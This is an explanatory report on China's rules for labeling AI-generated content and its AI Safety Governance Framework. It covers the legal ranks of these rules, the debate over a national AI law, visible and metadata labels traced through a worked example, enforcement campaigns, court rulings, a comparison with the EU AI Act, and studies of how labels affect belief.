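# China's AI content labeling rules and AI Safety Governance Framework

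## Who makes AI rules in China, and why is there no national AI law yet?

China's Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content (the Labeling Measures) require companies to mark text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes made by artificial intelligence. Some marks are for people to see or hear (explicit labels), and others are data in the file that only software can detect (implicit labels). The rules took effect on 1 September 2025, together with a national standard, GB 45438-2025 (the labeling standard), that specifies what the labels look like and contain. The AI Safety Governance Framework (the Framework) is a voluntary catalogue of AI risks and recommended countermeasures. A standards committee first published it in September 2024 and has revised it every September since, most recently as version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. A general AI law would rank above both documents. China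 does not have one yet, though the government has been planning one since 2023.

### The institutions

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's internet regulator and main AI rule-maker. It is a state agency and also, under a second name, the office of a Communist Party commission on cyberspace. The foreword of the labeling standard, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, uses the second name. The CAC can issue binding rules in its own field, usually together with other ministries. It issued the Labeling Measures with the industry ministry, the police ministry and the national broadcasting regulator, according to Loeb & Loeb's *China’s AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025). It also registers algorithms and helps draft regulations for the State Council, China's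 cabinet, but it cannot pass laws.

TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, writes technical documents. Its experts draft standards, and the state's standardization authorities issue them. TC260 has no inspectors and cannot fine anyone, but it is close to the CAC. The national computer emergency response center assembled research institutes and companies to draft version 2.0 of the Framework "under the guidance of" the CAC, according to the official announcement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. That version was released as a TC260 technical document. In the newsletter's interpretation, the CAC is in no hurry to write new binding rules and uses the yearly Framework to keep its influence in the meantime.

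Only the National People's Congress (NPC), the legislature, and its Standing Committee can pass national laws. The full NPC meets once a year, in March, so most laws go through the Standing Committee, which meets roughly every two months. The Standing Committee's permanent legal staff, the Legislative Affairs Commission, prepares the legislative plans, reworks bills between readings and checks lower rules for conflicts with the law, but it has no vote. Ministries draft most bills, the Ministry of Justice vets them and the State Council submits them to the Standing Committee. The State Council submitted 60 bills between 2021 and 2025, according to a vice minister of justice in Huanqiu's *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等* (2026). An AI law therefore needs a ministry willing to draft it and a place in the legislature's calendar. So far it has lacked a place in the calendar, and perhaps a willing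 ministry as well.

### The ladder of legal force

Chinese rules come in ranks, and the rank of a document decides what punishments its authors can write into it.

| Rank | Who issues it | Penalties it can create | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | NPC or its Standing Committee | Any, including detention | Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 |
| State Council regulation | State Council | Any except detention | No general AI regulation |
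| Ministry rule | CAC and other ministries | Warnings, public criticism, capped fines | Deep synthesis provisions; interim measures for generative AI |
| Normative document | The same agencies | None | Labeling Measures |
| Mandatory standard (GB) | Standardization authorities | None of its own | Labeling standard |
| Recommended standard (GB/T) | Standardization authorities | None | GB/T 45654-2025, on the security of generative AI services |
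| Guidance | TC260 and others | None | The Framework |

The mandatory labeling standard ranks below the Labeling Measures on paper, but in some respects it is just as binding. China's Standardization Law requires companies to follow mandatory standards, and regulators can pursue a company that ignores one under other statutes, such as those on product quality or consumer protection. Geopolitechs considers the authority of a GB (mandatory national) standard close to that of law, and says it can matter more than the law to a compliance officer, who needs to know exactly what to build. Recommended standards are voluntary unless a contract or a rule refers to them. In August 2026 the industry ministry put the number of key AI standards of all kinds at nearly 200, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026).

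The Labeling Measures appear to rank below ministry rules, though their title doesn't settle the question because Chinese agencies use *banfa*, "measures", for both ministry rules and lesser documents. Under the Legislation Law, the head of a ministry signs a ministry rule into force by order, and the CAC followed that procedure for the interim measures on generative AI. The agencies instead issued the Labeling Measures under a numbered notice, No. 2 of 2025, addressed to provincial internet, telecoms, police and broadcasting offices; a translation circulates as Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A CAC official also described the new text, in a statement reposted on zgm.cn, as refining the labeling requirements of earlier "ministry rules", which suggests that it ranks below them.

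The penalty clause is weak evidence for this reading. Under Article 13, in the copy that Zhejiang A&F University posted, the authorities handle violations according to existing laws, State Council regulations and ministry rules. A normative document can't go further, because under the Administrative Penalty Law only laws, regulations and rules can create a penalty. But ministry rules often include the same sort of clause by choice. If the CAC had issued a ministry rule, it could have added warnings, public criticism and fines, which the State Council caps at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) in ordinary cases. Instead, a company that leaves off a label can be fined only if it has also broken an existing law, regulation or ministry rule.

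Much of what the 2025 labeling rules added was detail, because earlier rules already required labels. The deep synthesis provisions, in force since January 2023, cover deepfakes and other software that generates or alters media. Article 16 requires providers to put marks in the files, and Article 17 requires a conspicuous label where the content could confuse or mislead the public. The interim measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, extend the labeling duty to public chatbots and image generators. Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI Generated Content* (2025) describes the labeling rules as a way to implement these two texts and an earlier one on recommendation algorithms.

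China's national statutes address AI in one short passage, Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law, which the Standing Committee amended in 2025. Since 1 January 2026, the article has committed the state to support AI research, build up training data and computing power, improve ethical norms, and strengthen "risk monitoring and assessment and security supervision". The quotation is from *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence* (Cowhig, 2026), a translation of a newspaper essay by Zou Xuegeng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law. Zou values the article because it writes into statute the approach of pursuing development and security together, which had been scattered over lower-level rules. That is fair, but the article's first paragraph is about what the state will do. It gives companies no duties, users no rights and regulators no power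 to fine, so it would be hard to decide a lawsuit with it.

### The AI law in the official plans

The State Council first included a draft AI law in its 2023 legislative work plan, among the bills that ministries were preparing to submit to the Standing Committee. It listed the law again in 2024, but in 2025 replaced it with a general promise to advance legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. Members of the NPC kept proposing an AI law in their own bills, but Changhao noted in *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals* that the legislature's committees had nothing meaningful to report on it at the end of that year.

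The 2026 plans came out together on 11 May. The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会２０２６年度立法工作计划* (2026), its legislative plan for the year, schedules 34 bills, with 15 already under review and 19 due for a first reading. None concerns AI. AI appears instead among the preparatory projects, which the Standing Committee will take up if circumstances allow. That list includes a telecommunications law and a pharmacists' law but names no AI law. It mentions AI as one of several areas, along with farm support and online violence, in which "legislative projects" need more research and drafting.

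The preface to the State Council's 2026 legislative plan promises to accelerate "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence", as translated in China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). But the plan then lists 14 draft laws for submission during the year and 28 more in preparation, and an AI law is in neither list. The lists alone suggest that the law has moved backward since 2023. However, a catch-all at the end covers projects that Party and government leaders assign later, so an AI bill could still be added that way.

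During 2026, however, officials' statements moved toward a national AI law. In March the Standing Committee promised to "strengthen research" on AI legislation, an early stage of lawmaking, according to China Daily's *Top legislature supports reform, development through quality legislation* (2026). Days later, Justice Minister He Rong spoke of accelerating that research, according to Xinhua's *Minister* (2026). On 31 July Jiang Yi, spokesperson of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning ministry, went further and said the NDRC would speed up the legislative process for the AI law itself, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*.

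The latest statement came at an NDRC press conference on 3 November 2026. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that Wang Ruomeng, deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, said China would review its experience of governing AI and speed up "foundational, comprehensive" legislation. Wang also promised faster work on separate laws for data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, and a set of safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of an AI system. The NDRC wants other countries to join in working out safety standards, according to 财闻's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026). As reported, Wang offered no draft or date. It is also unclear how much the general law would contain, since much of the substance could go into the separate laws.

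Three days later the Standing Committee closed its session, having passed laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctica, and a revised Water Law. The only AI item in Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) was the ratification of an agreement to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The Standing Committee normally reads a bill three times over several sessions, so an AI bill that reached it early in 2027 would probably not pass before the end of that year unless the leadership ordered it to move faster.

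### One law, or one step at a time?

Legal scholars have pushed hardest for a single AI law, and several groups have drafted one. In 2023 a team under Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law that would require developers to get a permit for risky activities on a "negative list" and let them do the rest after registering. In 2024 Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law and colleagues at other institutions published a rival draft with separate chapters on users' rights and liability. Zhejiang University published another in October 2026. These scholars all believe that some questions arise in every industry, such as who is liable when an AI system does harm or what people can demand of a company that has used AI to judge them, and that the CAC cannot answer these questions with rules about online content.

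The low legal rank of the existing rules is another argument for a national law. Regulators using normative documents must rely on penalties set elsewhere in law, and ministry rules can impose only small ones. Some pressure also comes from the security side of government. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks to be set up soon, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). That system might not take the form of a statute, however, and his remarks don't show that he supports any particular draft.

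Zhi Zhenfeng, also of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and Dai Xin of Peking University's law school argue for legislating step by step in an interview excerpted in China Daily as *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026). They argue that AI in a hospital and AI in a video app carry different risks, and that a law general enough to cover both would be too general to guide anyone. Narrow rules, court cases and local pilots, they say, let the state find out what works before it commits itself. For now, they want legislators to focus on removing legal barriers to AI development and filling specific gaps in data, intellectual property and liability law.

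Government practice has followed this line. The justice ministry has a slogan for short, quick laws with a narrow target, and according to Huanqiu, its vice minister praised the method at the same press conference where she promised a comprehensive AI law. Officials' statements also show a worry about slowing industry. In July the NDRC's Jiang compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, and the NDRC, whose business is growth, now speaks most often for the law. Xu Anbiao, a member of the NPC Standing Committee, called AI legislation a global problem that requires balancing regulation of the technology with support for it (陈, 陈 and colleagues, 2026, *外媒关注中国高质量立法*).

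The two camps disagree less than this suggests. Zhi and Dai expect a comprehensive law eventually, "once the necessary conditions are in place". They also concede that rank is a problem, and want the rules on algorithm registration, transparency and security assessment raised to a higher legal rank to improve enforcement. The camps differ on when to pass a comprehensive law and whether the gaps can be left until then.

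Liability is the best test of that, and the courts have already acted on it. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on how judges should decide AI disputes, including those over face-swapping and voice cloning. According to Yablonskaya (2026) in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, the court chose a fault-based rule for generative AI that exists only as software, so a victim who shows harm must also show that the provider was at fault. The more autonomous the system, the more care its developer and provider owe. This partly supports Zhi and Dai, since the court did it without a new statute. But the court was interpreting laws that legislators wrote for other purposes, and judges cannot create a duty to test a model before its release or a regulator with the power to stop one.

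## What must be labeled, by whom and how?

The 14 articles of the Labeling Measures impose duties on services that generate content, app stores, distribution platforms (social networks, video sites and other services where users publish) and users. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has a full English translation, *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025). Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* includes the Chinese text alongside another translation, as well as the CAC's answers to reporters' questions.

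An example shows how the duties fit together. Suppose Li, a user in China, asks an app for a realistic picture of a flooded street. The picture is 1,080 pixels wide and 1,440 high. Li downloads it and posts it on a social network, where Wang takes a screenshot and posts that on another network.

### Before Li opens the app

App stores have the earliest duty. When a store reviews an app for listing, it must ask the developer whether the app generates content with AI (Article 7). If it does, the store must check the developer's materials on labeling, but the article does not require the store to test the app's output for labels. The developer must also submit labeling materials when it registers its algorithm or goes through a security assessment (Article 12), and must explain in its user agreement what the labels look like (Article 8).

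Article 2 limits the Labeling Measures to companies that already fall under the earlier rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI. The labeling standard defines a generating service broadly, as any organization or person that offers AI generation to the public, including through an API (a connection that lets other software use a model). So if Li's app runs on another company's model, that company may have labeling duties too. The CAC told reporters that some activities, such as news publishing and film production, may have their own labeling rules, and that those rules take precedence.

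### The label that people can see

Article 4 requires an explicit label only for content that could confuse the public under the test in the deep synthesis provisions. Li's flooded street clearly meets that test, but a cartoon dragon might not. An appendix to the standard lists typical services that can cause confusion: chatbots and writing tools, synthetic voices, face swapping, immersive scenes, and generators of images, music and video. On a broad reading of that list, almost every generative service needs explicit labels. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), from the Oxford China Policy Lab, points out that the rules never clearly define what counts as confusing.

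The standard has separate requirements for each kind of content:

| Content | Form of the label | Position | Size, length or speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Words, or a small raised mark containing "AI" | Start, end or a suitable place in the middle | Clear font and color, no minimum size |
| Image | Words | Edge or corner | Letters at least 5% as high as the shortest side |
| Audio | Spoken words, or a rhythm of short-long, short-short | Start, end or a suitable place in the middle | Speech at normal speed, about 120 to 160 Chinese characters a minute |
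| Video | Words | Edge or corner of the opening picture; later as well if the service wishes | Letters at least 5% of the shortest side, for at least 2 seconds |
| Virtual scene | Words | Edge or corner of the opening picture; later as well if the service wishes | Letters at least 5% of the shortest side |

A label in words must combine 人工智能 (artificial intelligence) or "AI" with 生成 (generated), 合成 (synthesized) or both. "AI生成" is enough, but a company logo isn't, and neither is "AI" alone on an image. The characters on Li's picture must be at least 54 pixels high.

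The audio rhythm is Morse code for "AI", with a pause between the two letters. Geopolitechs' translation of the standard omits this pause, which turns the rhythm into the letter L. For voice assistants and navigation systems, "start" and "end" refer to the start and end of each exchange, so users could hear a spoken label very often.

Someone who skips the opening of an hour-long film could miss the only label in the picture if it lasts just two seconds. Article 4 partly makes up for this by requiring another notice around the player. The Chinese text calls for labels in the opening frames "and" around the player, though the Geopolitechs translation says "or". But the notice around the player is part of the website or app, so it isn't included when the file is copied elsewhere.

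For text and audio, a service can put the label in its interface instead of in the content. A chatbot can comply by keeping a label at the bottom of the screen. But if the service lets users download, copy or export the content, it must make sure the file itself contains an explicit label. Li's downloaded picture must have the words in its corner. The rule is harder to apply to a paragraph that someone copies out of a chatbot, because there may be no file.

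Li can also ask for a copy without the explicit label and doesn't have to give a reason. OCPL gives the example of an artist who is willing to disclose the use of AI but doesn't want a large mark on the work. Article 9 lets the app provide the copy if its user agreement makes clear that Li must now label the picture and is responsible for its use. The app must keep logs for at least six months. In the Chinese text, these include information on who received the content, which AGORA's translation omits.

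The exception delays the explicit label but doesn't waive it for published work. According to the CAC's answers, Li must declare the picture as AI-made and add an explicit label before publishing it. The implicit label must stay in the file because Article 9 covers only explicit labels.

### The label in the file

The duty to add an implicit label has no test of confusion. Under Article 5, services must write one into the metadata of the files they generate, which means a block of descriptive data stored with the content, and the cartoon dragon needs one as much as the flooded street. The label is a short string of text under the name "AIGC", with seven fields:

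| Field | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Label | 1 if the content is AI-made, 2 if it may be, 3 if someone suspects that it is |
| ContentProducer | Name or code of the service that generated the content |
| ProduceID | That service's unique number for the content |
| ReservedCode1 | Optional security data from the generating service |
| ContentPropagator | Name or code of the distribution platform |
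| PropagateID | The platform's unique number for the content |
| ReservedCode2 | Optional security data from the platform |

When the app creates Li's picture, it writes 1 in the first field. It enters its own name and number in both the producer's and the platform's fields, because no platform is involved yet. No field records Li's name, the date or the prompt. Anyone trying to trace the picture to Li would have to give the company the number and ask for its records.

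A file may contain only one such label, with room for one platform's name. If a picture moves from platform to platform with its metadata intact, each platform would presumably overwrite the previous one's name. The label would then show where the picture was made and where it was last posted, but not the platforms in between.

The two reserved fields are meant to protect the label against tampering. The rest of the label is plain text, and someone with a metadata editor could delete it, change it or paste it into a real photograph. In an example in the standard, the generating service digitally signs the metadata and stores the signature in ReservedCode1. A platform could then check whether anyone has altered the label. But the standard does not require this, so a service can leave the field unused.

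TC260 has provided the technical details in nonbinding practice guides. Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guidelines on coding rules* (2025) lists one from March 2025, which covers the codes that identify service providers. Six more followed in August 2025, days before the rules took effect. According to MLex's *China's issues guidelines on labeling, detecting AI-generated content* (2025), they cover metadata in text, image, audio and video files, how to protect that metadata, and how to detect AI-generated content.

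The image guide specifies where programmers should put the label in each file format. According to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Image Content* (2025), its general method uses XMP, an existing standard for embedding descriptive data, and it includes sample Python code. Without a common location, a social network would have to look for the label wherever each app's programmers had chosen to put it.

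Digital watermarks are optional. A watermark is a pattern hidden in the content itself, such as slight changes to pixels, so it doesn't depend on the metadata. Article 5 only encourages watermarks, and the standard permits them without setting requirements. The CAC explained that watermarks in media files and hidden labels inside text are still technically difficult or could raise companies' costs.

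### When Li posts the picture

Article 10 obliges Li to declare that the picture is AI-made and to label it with the platform's own tool. The platform must provide the tool and remind users to declare. But under Article 6 the platform checks the metadata before it considers what Li has declared, and the result determines the notice it must put beside the post:

- If the metadata clearly marks the picture as AI-made, the notice must tell the public that it is.
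- If the platform finds no implicit label but Li declares the picture, the notice must warn that it may be AI-made.
- If there is no implicit label and no declaration, but the platform detects an explicit label or other traces of AI, it must treat the picture as suspected and warn the public accordingly.

In all three cases the platform must also write the picture's status, the platform's name or code, and a content number into the metadata. The status is recorded as 1, 2 or 3 to match the three cases. If the platform finds nothing and Li declares nothing, Article 6 requires no notice.

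The order makes sense as a ranking of evidence. The metadata normally comes from the company that made the picture, while Li's own declaration, which the platform can't check, produces only a "may be". The words "AI generated" in the corner justify only suspicion, perhaps because anyone can type them onto a photograph.

The ranking doesn't cover files whose metadata already contains a 2 or a 3 from an earlier platform. Such a file has an implicit label, so it doesn't fit the cases for files without one, but the label doesn't clearly mark the content as AI-made either. The obvious solution is to carry the earlier status over, though Article 6 doesn't provide for it.

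The rules are also unclear about how hard a platform must look for traces of AI. OCPL reads Article 6 as requiring active detection, and the article does order platforms to take the measures it lists. However, the duty to warn of suspected content begins only when the platform has detected something, and neither the Labeling Measures nor the standard sets a minimum accuracy for detection. OCPL also considers TC260's detection guide vague. A platform with a poor detector could therefore argue that it has complied.

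None of this affects Li's first post. The file still has its metadata, so the network must tell viewers that the picture is AI-made, even if Li forgot to declare it.

### When Wang posts a screenshot

A screenshot is a new file made from whatever is on the screen. It doesn't inherit the metadata of Li's picture. The network's notice stays behind too if Wang captures only the picture, because the notice is beside the post. The words in the corner survive, since they are part of the picture, unless Wang crops them out. What the second network must do then depends on Wang and on its own software:

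| What someone posts | Explicit label in the picture | Implicit label | Notice that the platform must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li's downloaded file | Yes | Yes | AI-made |
| Li's file from the Article 9 exception, posted without adding a label | No | Yes | AI-made |
| Full screenshot, Wang declares it | Yes | No | May be AI-made |
| Full screenshot, Wang declares nothing | Yes | No | Suspected, if the platform spots the words or other traces |
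| Cropped screenshot, Wang declares it | No | No | May be AI-made |
| Cropped screenshot, Wang declares nothing | No | No | Suspected, if the platform detects traces; otherwise none |

Critics of metadata labels can point to the last row, where Wang removed a hidden label without special skill or software, and possibly without meaning to. Screenshots are only one way to lose metadata. OCPL lists converting a file to another format, exporting it again from editing software and uploading it to a different platform.

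Defenders of the rules respond that the metadata was meant to work with other measures. An expert commentary on Huanqiu (环球网) describes a system that combines labels at the source, app-store review, platform checks and user declarations. Pan Helin, a commentator quoted in a Huanqiu report, concedes that labels will not be enough as AI content becomes more realistic, and wants AI detection to supplement them.

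This answer works if Wang is honest and knows where the picture came from. Article 10 applies to everyone who publishes AI-made content, so Wang has the same duty to declare as Li. But if someone else had already cropped the picture, Wang might think the flood was real and not know to declare it. And if Wang wants people to believe in the flood, Wang has a reason not to declare the picture. Labeling then depends on the platform's detector.

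Detectors are weakest in some of the cases where the rules most depend on them. OCPL cites tests in which commercial detectors scored 91% on images made entirely by AI, but 55% when AI had altered only part of a real image. Detectors trained on one model's images can lose up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on images from newer models, and compression lowers accuracy further. The rules therefore work fairly well for users who forget to label AI content, but much less well against those who intend to deceive, though preventing deception is a major reason for requiring labels.

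A plain screenshot keeps the explicit label but loses the metadata. The label is still easy to remove on purpose. If the words are at the very bottom of Li's picture, Wang can crop them out and lose only about 4% of the picture's height. A watermark spread through the pixels would be harder to remove, although OCPL notes that strong compression, or regenerating the image with AI, can destroy watermarks too.

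Article 10 forbids anyone to "maliciously" delete, alter, forge or conceal a label, or to provide tools or services for doing so. It also forbids using improper labels to harm other people's rights, which could cover putting an AI label on a rival's genuine photograph. Wang would probably break the ban on deleting labels by cropping out the words to pass the flood off as news. Taking a screenshot to send to friends also removes the metadata, but it's hard to call that malicious. The Labeling Measures don't define "maliciously", so it is unclear whether an artist who crops out a label for the sake of appearance would break the ban.

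### The EU's Article 50

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act sets stricter requirements for hidden marks than China's rules do, but requires less of platforms and private users. Its duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). Systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to start marking their output, as reported in 凤凰网's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026). Providers of generative AI must now mark text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form that is as robust as feasible, or risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. "Deployers", a term that excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, must separately disclose deepfakes and some AI texts on matters of public interest. Sekwenz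 (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, explains that platforms are covered mainly by another law, the Digital Services Act, which lists prominent markings among the measures that very large platforms can take against systemic risks. In the EU, then, Article 50 would not require Li to label the flooded street if he posted it as a private person, or require the network to check the file. The hidden mark might last longer than in China, because the March 2026 draft of the EU's voluntary code of practice called for both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Common EU technical standards for the marks are still in preparation, whereas Chinese companies had theirs about six months before the rules took effect.

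## Are the labeling rules enforced, and do they work?

The CAC often enforces the labeling rules, but its enforcement totals are poor evidence of whether the rules work. Most AI content can remain unlabeled even after a regulator deletes millions of posts, and viewers can notice a label and still believe the content.

### What the CAC has done

The CAC imposed an early round of sanctions on 25 November 2025, twelve weeks after the rules took effect. It warned mobile apps that had failed to label AI content, ordered corrections and had some apps removed from app stores, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals*.

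On 28 April 2026, the CAC announced that inspections had found labeling failures in three products from ByteDance, which owns TikTok and its Chinese sister app Douyin (Jiang, 2026, *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*). The products were Jianying, the Chinese version of the video editor CapCut; Maoxiang, an app for creating and chatting with AI characters; and Jimeng AI, which generates images and video. The CAC accused them of breaking the Cybersecurity Law, the interim measures for generative AI and the Labeling Measures, according to TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026). The first two matter because the Labeling Measures create no penalties of their own.

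Local regulators summoned the operators, ordered corrections, issued warnings and penalized the staff responsible. Reuters noted that the CAC gave no details of the penalties. The published accounts also do not specify whether the visible labels, the hidden ones or both were missing. Other companies therefore learned that the CAC checks labels, but not what penalties they would face for violations. Experts had already complained in February that the penalties were unclear, according to Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026).

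Most of the CAC's published figures come from campaigns against content, in which it orders platforms to delete posts and punish accounts. In February 2026 it targeted unlabeled AI content. *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (Li, 2026) called this the first major enforcement action disclosed since the rules began. The violations included fabricated stories and impersonation of public figures, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026). Many of the posts might therefore have been illegal even with a label. MLex's *China's platforms purge 37,000 noncompliant clips in content labeling crackdown* (2026), Yicai Global (2026) and TMTPost reported later campaigns on short videos. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) covers a wider campaign, whose results the CAC published in September.

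| Announced in 2026 | Target | Items removed | Accounts penalized | Labels added or corrected | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Unlabeled AI content | 543,000 | 13,421 | Not given | TechNode |
| 21 March | Short videos: AI content, staged drama and marketing | 37,000 | 3,400 | 600,000 | MLex |
| 12 May | Fake, misleading or hard-to-verify short videos, since January | 520,000 | 68,000 | Not given | Yicai Global |
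| 10 July | Short videos with missing or wrong labels, over two months | 241,000 | 21,000 | 1,275,000 | TMTPost |
| 2 September | AI misuse in general | 5,610,000 | 49,000 | Not given | Xinhua |

The rows can't be added up, because the periods overlap and the CAC counted different things. The May total covers more than four months but is smaller than the February one, perhaps because it includes only short videos. The July examples are about staged scenes that creators passed off as real, not about AI. They include a courier collapsing at the roadside with a child and a couple fighting over a bride price.

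The September campaign removed by far the most items and dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps, but its results don't measure labeling. The CAC's notice, 中国网信网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), describes seven types of case: AI remakes of classic novels, false information, impersonation, violent or vulgar content, harm to minors, fake accounts run by AI, and AI services with sexual or otherwise harmful content. None of the seven is simply a missing label. The notice mentions labels only in praising chatbots such as Doubao and Qwen for applying the labeling rules more strictly.

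In May the CAC also ordered platforms to make uploaders choose a content label before publishing a short video, according to Xinhua's *China mandates content labeling for short videos* (2026). *AI内容强制标识管理，为技术创新划定红线* (申, 2026), a commentary on a state news site, reports that the major platforms had done this by 14 June and that "contains AI-generated content" is one of the six labels uploaders must choose from. It presents the rule as a shift from punishing fakes afterwards to blocking them beforehand, but someone who wants to deceive can still choose the wrong label.

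### What the courts have done

In March 2026 a Beijing court ruled against a user who made AI videos about a dead livestreaming host. The videos falsely claimed the host had relied on pills and alcohol to work and had been pressured to stream for 15 hours a day. The host's agency sued over the damage to its own reputation and won an apology and compensation, according to China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026).

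The court held that people must verify AI-made content before they publish it, and noted that the user had neither labeled the videos nor cited sources. The missing label counted against the user, but the claims were also false, which a label would not have changed. The ruling still gives users a reason to follow the labeling rules even if the CAC never notices a violation, because someone who skips the label may be in a weaker position when a victim sues.

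The Supreme People's Court's September opinion on AI disputes does less to support labeling directly. *AI Regulation China Sets 24 Civil Liability Rules* (Mills, 2026) mentions no rule on labels among the opinion's 24 articles. Judges could presumably still treat a missing label as a sign of fault, as the Beijing court did. But the opinion protects people whose face or voice others use without consent, and labeling a cloned voice "AI generated" is not a substitute for consent.

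### How much AI content carries a label?

Nobody has published a systematic, independent measurement of how many AI-made posts on Chinese platforms carry labels. It would require a sample of posts, a reliable way to tell which were made with AI, and a count of how many of those had labels.

The official figures don't show how well social platforms are labeling AI content, because they leave out AI posts that went up without a notice. In the first four months, AI services including Doubao, DeepSeek and Qwen labeled more than 150 billion items, and leading social platforms put notices on more than 220 million, according to Xinhua. The services labeled nearly 700 times as many items as the platforms did, but most of what people generate, such as a chatbot's answer to a homework question, probably never reaches a social network, so the gap doesn't mean that users stripped the labels.

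There are signs that a large amount of AI content has gone unlabeled. In March 2026, more than six months after the rules took effect, the CAC acknowledged that inconsistent standards across platforms had let AI content go unlabeled (Yang 2026, *China's internet regulator announces new video standards*). In the month before that statement, the six platforms in the March campaign had added labels to more than 600,000 videos. Some of those videos were staged rather than made with AI, so the figure overstates how many unlabeled AI videos the platforms found, but it also leaves out any they missed.

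A market for removing labels has also emerged. Xinhua reporters searched e-commerce and social media sites and found tools openly advertised for as little as 9.9 yuan (about $1.40), as well as custom services costing thousands. Shen Yulin, deputy director of Gansu province's computing center, told them that platforms have different standards and detection abilities, so content that one platform flags as AI may pass on another. Evasion can therefore be cheap, but the prices don't show how many people pay for it.

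Evidence from outside China suggests what an audit of Chinese platforms might find. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) sampled TikTok twice and found no label on 58% of the AI content the first time and 41% the second. TikTok had apparently added the label itself in only one case, so nearly all the labels depended on creators disclosing their use of AI. Chinese platforms have a legal duty to check metadata and may do better. But according to *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), even in Europe "little systematic and independent empirical evidence yet exists" on how platforms label AI content.

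### Do labels change what people believe or do?

The most worrying Chinese experiment is by Lin and Zhang, who showed 433 people true and false social media posts about science, with and without an AI label. The label made true posts less credible and false posts more credible. If this result holds more widely, labels make people worse at telling true from false. But each participant rated only eight short posts, all on food safety and disease and in the style of the social network Weibo, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts*. The researchers also recruited participants between March and May 2025, before the rules made labels common. The result may not apply to video, where a label signals that the events shown may never have happened.

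*How AI-Generated Content Shapes User Trust* (2026), a video experiment from Hohai University in Nanjing, varied both the label and the quality of the clip. People who saw the label found the video less authentic, but the label had no direct effect on their trust, willingness to act on the content or intention to share it. An online experiment by Li, Yang and Yu with 236 people found that labeling had no significant overall effect on credibility, though a sample of that size could easily miss a small effect.

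A label's wording may also affect how people respond. Gong, Peng and colleagues, in *The paradox of AI content labeling*, compared clear, ambiguous and absent labels and linked a label's clarity to whether people avoid the content. Chinese platforms use vaguer notices, such as "may be" AI-made, when a file has lost its metadata, so viewers may react differently to the same picture depending on whether its metadata is intact.

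*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025), the largest study, reports two experiments conducted in late 2023 with a total of 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw a real social media post with an AI-made image that fact-checkers or journalists had found misleading. The post had either no label or one of several kinds. In the first experiment, a plain "AI-Generated" label lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, which would move a typical participant from the middle of the group to about the 44th percentile of belief. In the second, a label that both disclosed the use of AI and warned that the image could mislead lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations, which would move that participant to about the 37th percentile.

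The plain label hardly changed what people said they would do. In the first experiment, its effect on willingness to share was 0.04 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero, and the effects on liking and commenting were just as small. Wittenberg and colleagues found that labels calling the content "manipulated" or "false", without mentioning AI, did reduce the intention to share. China's compulsory wording, such as "AI生成" ("AI generated"), resembles the plain label. It describes how the content was made without indicating whether it is misleading, so it probably does little to stop a rumor from spreading.

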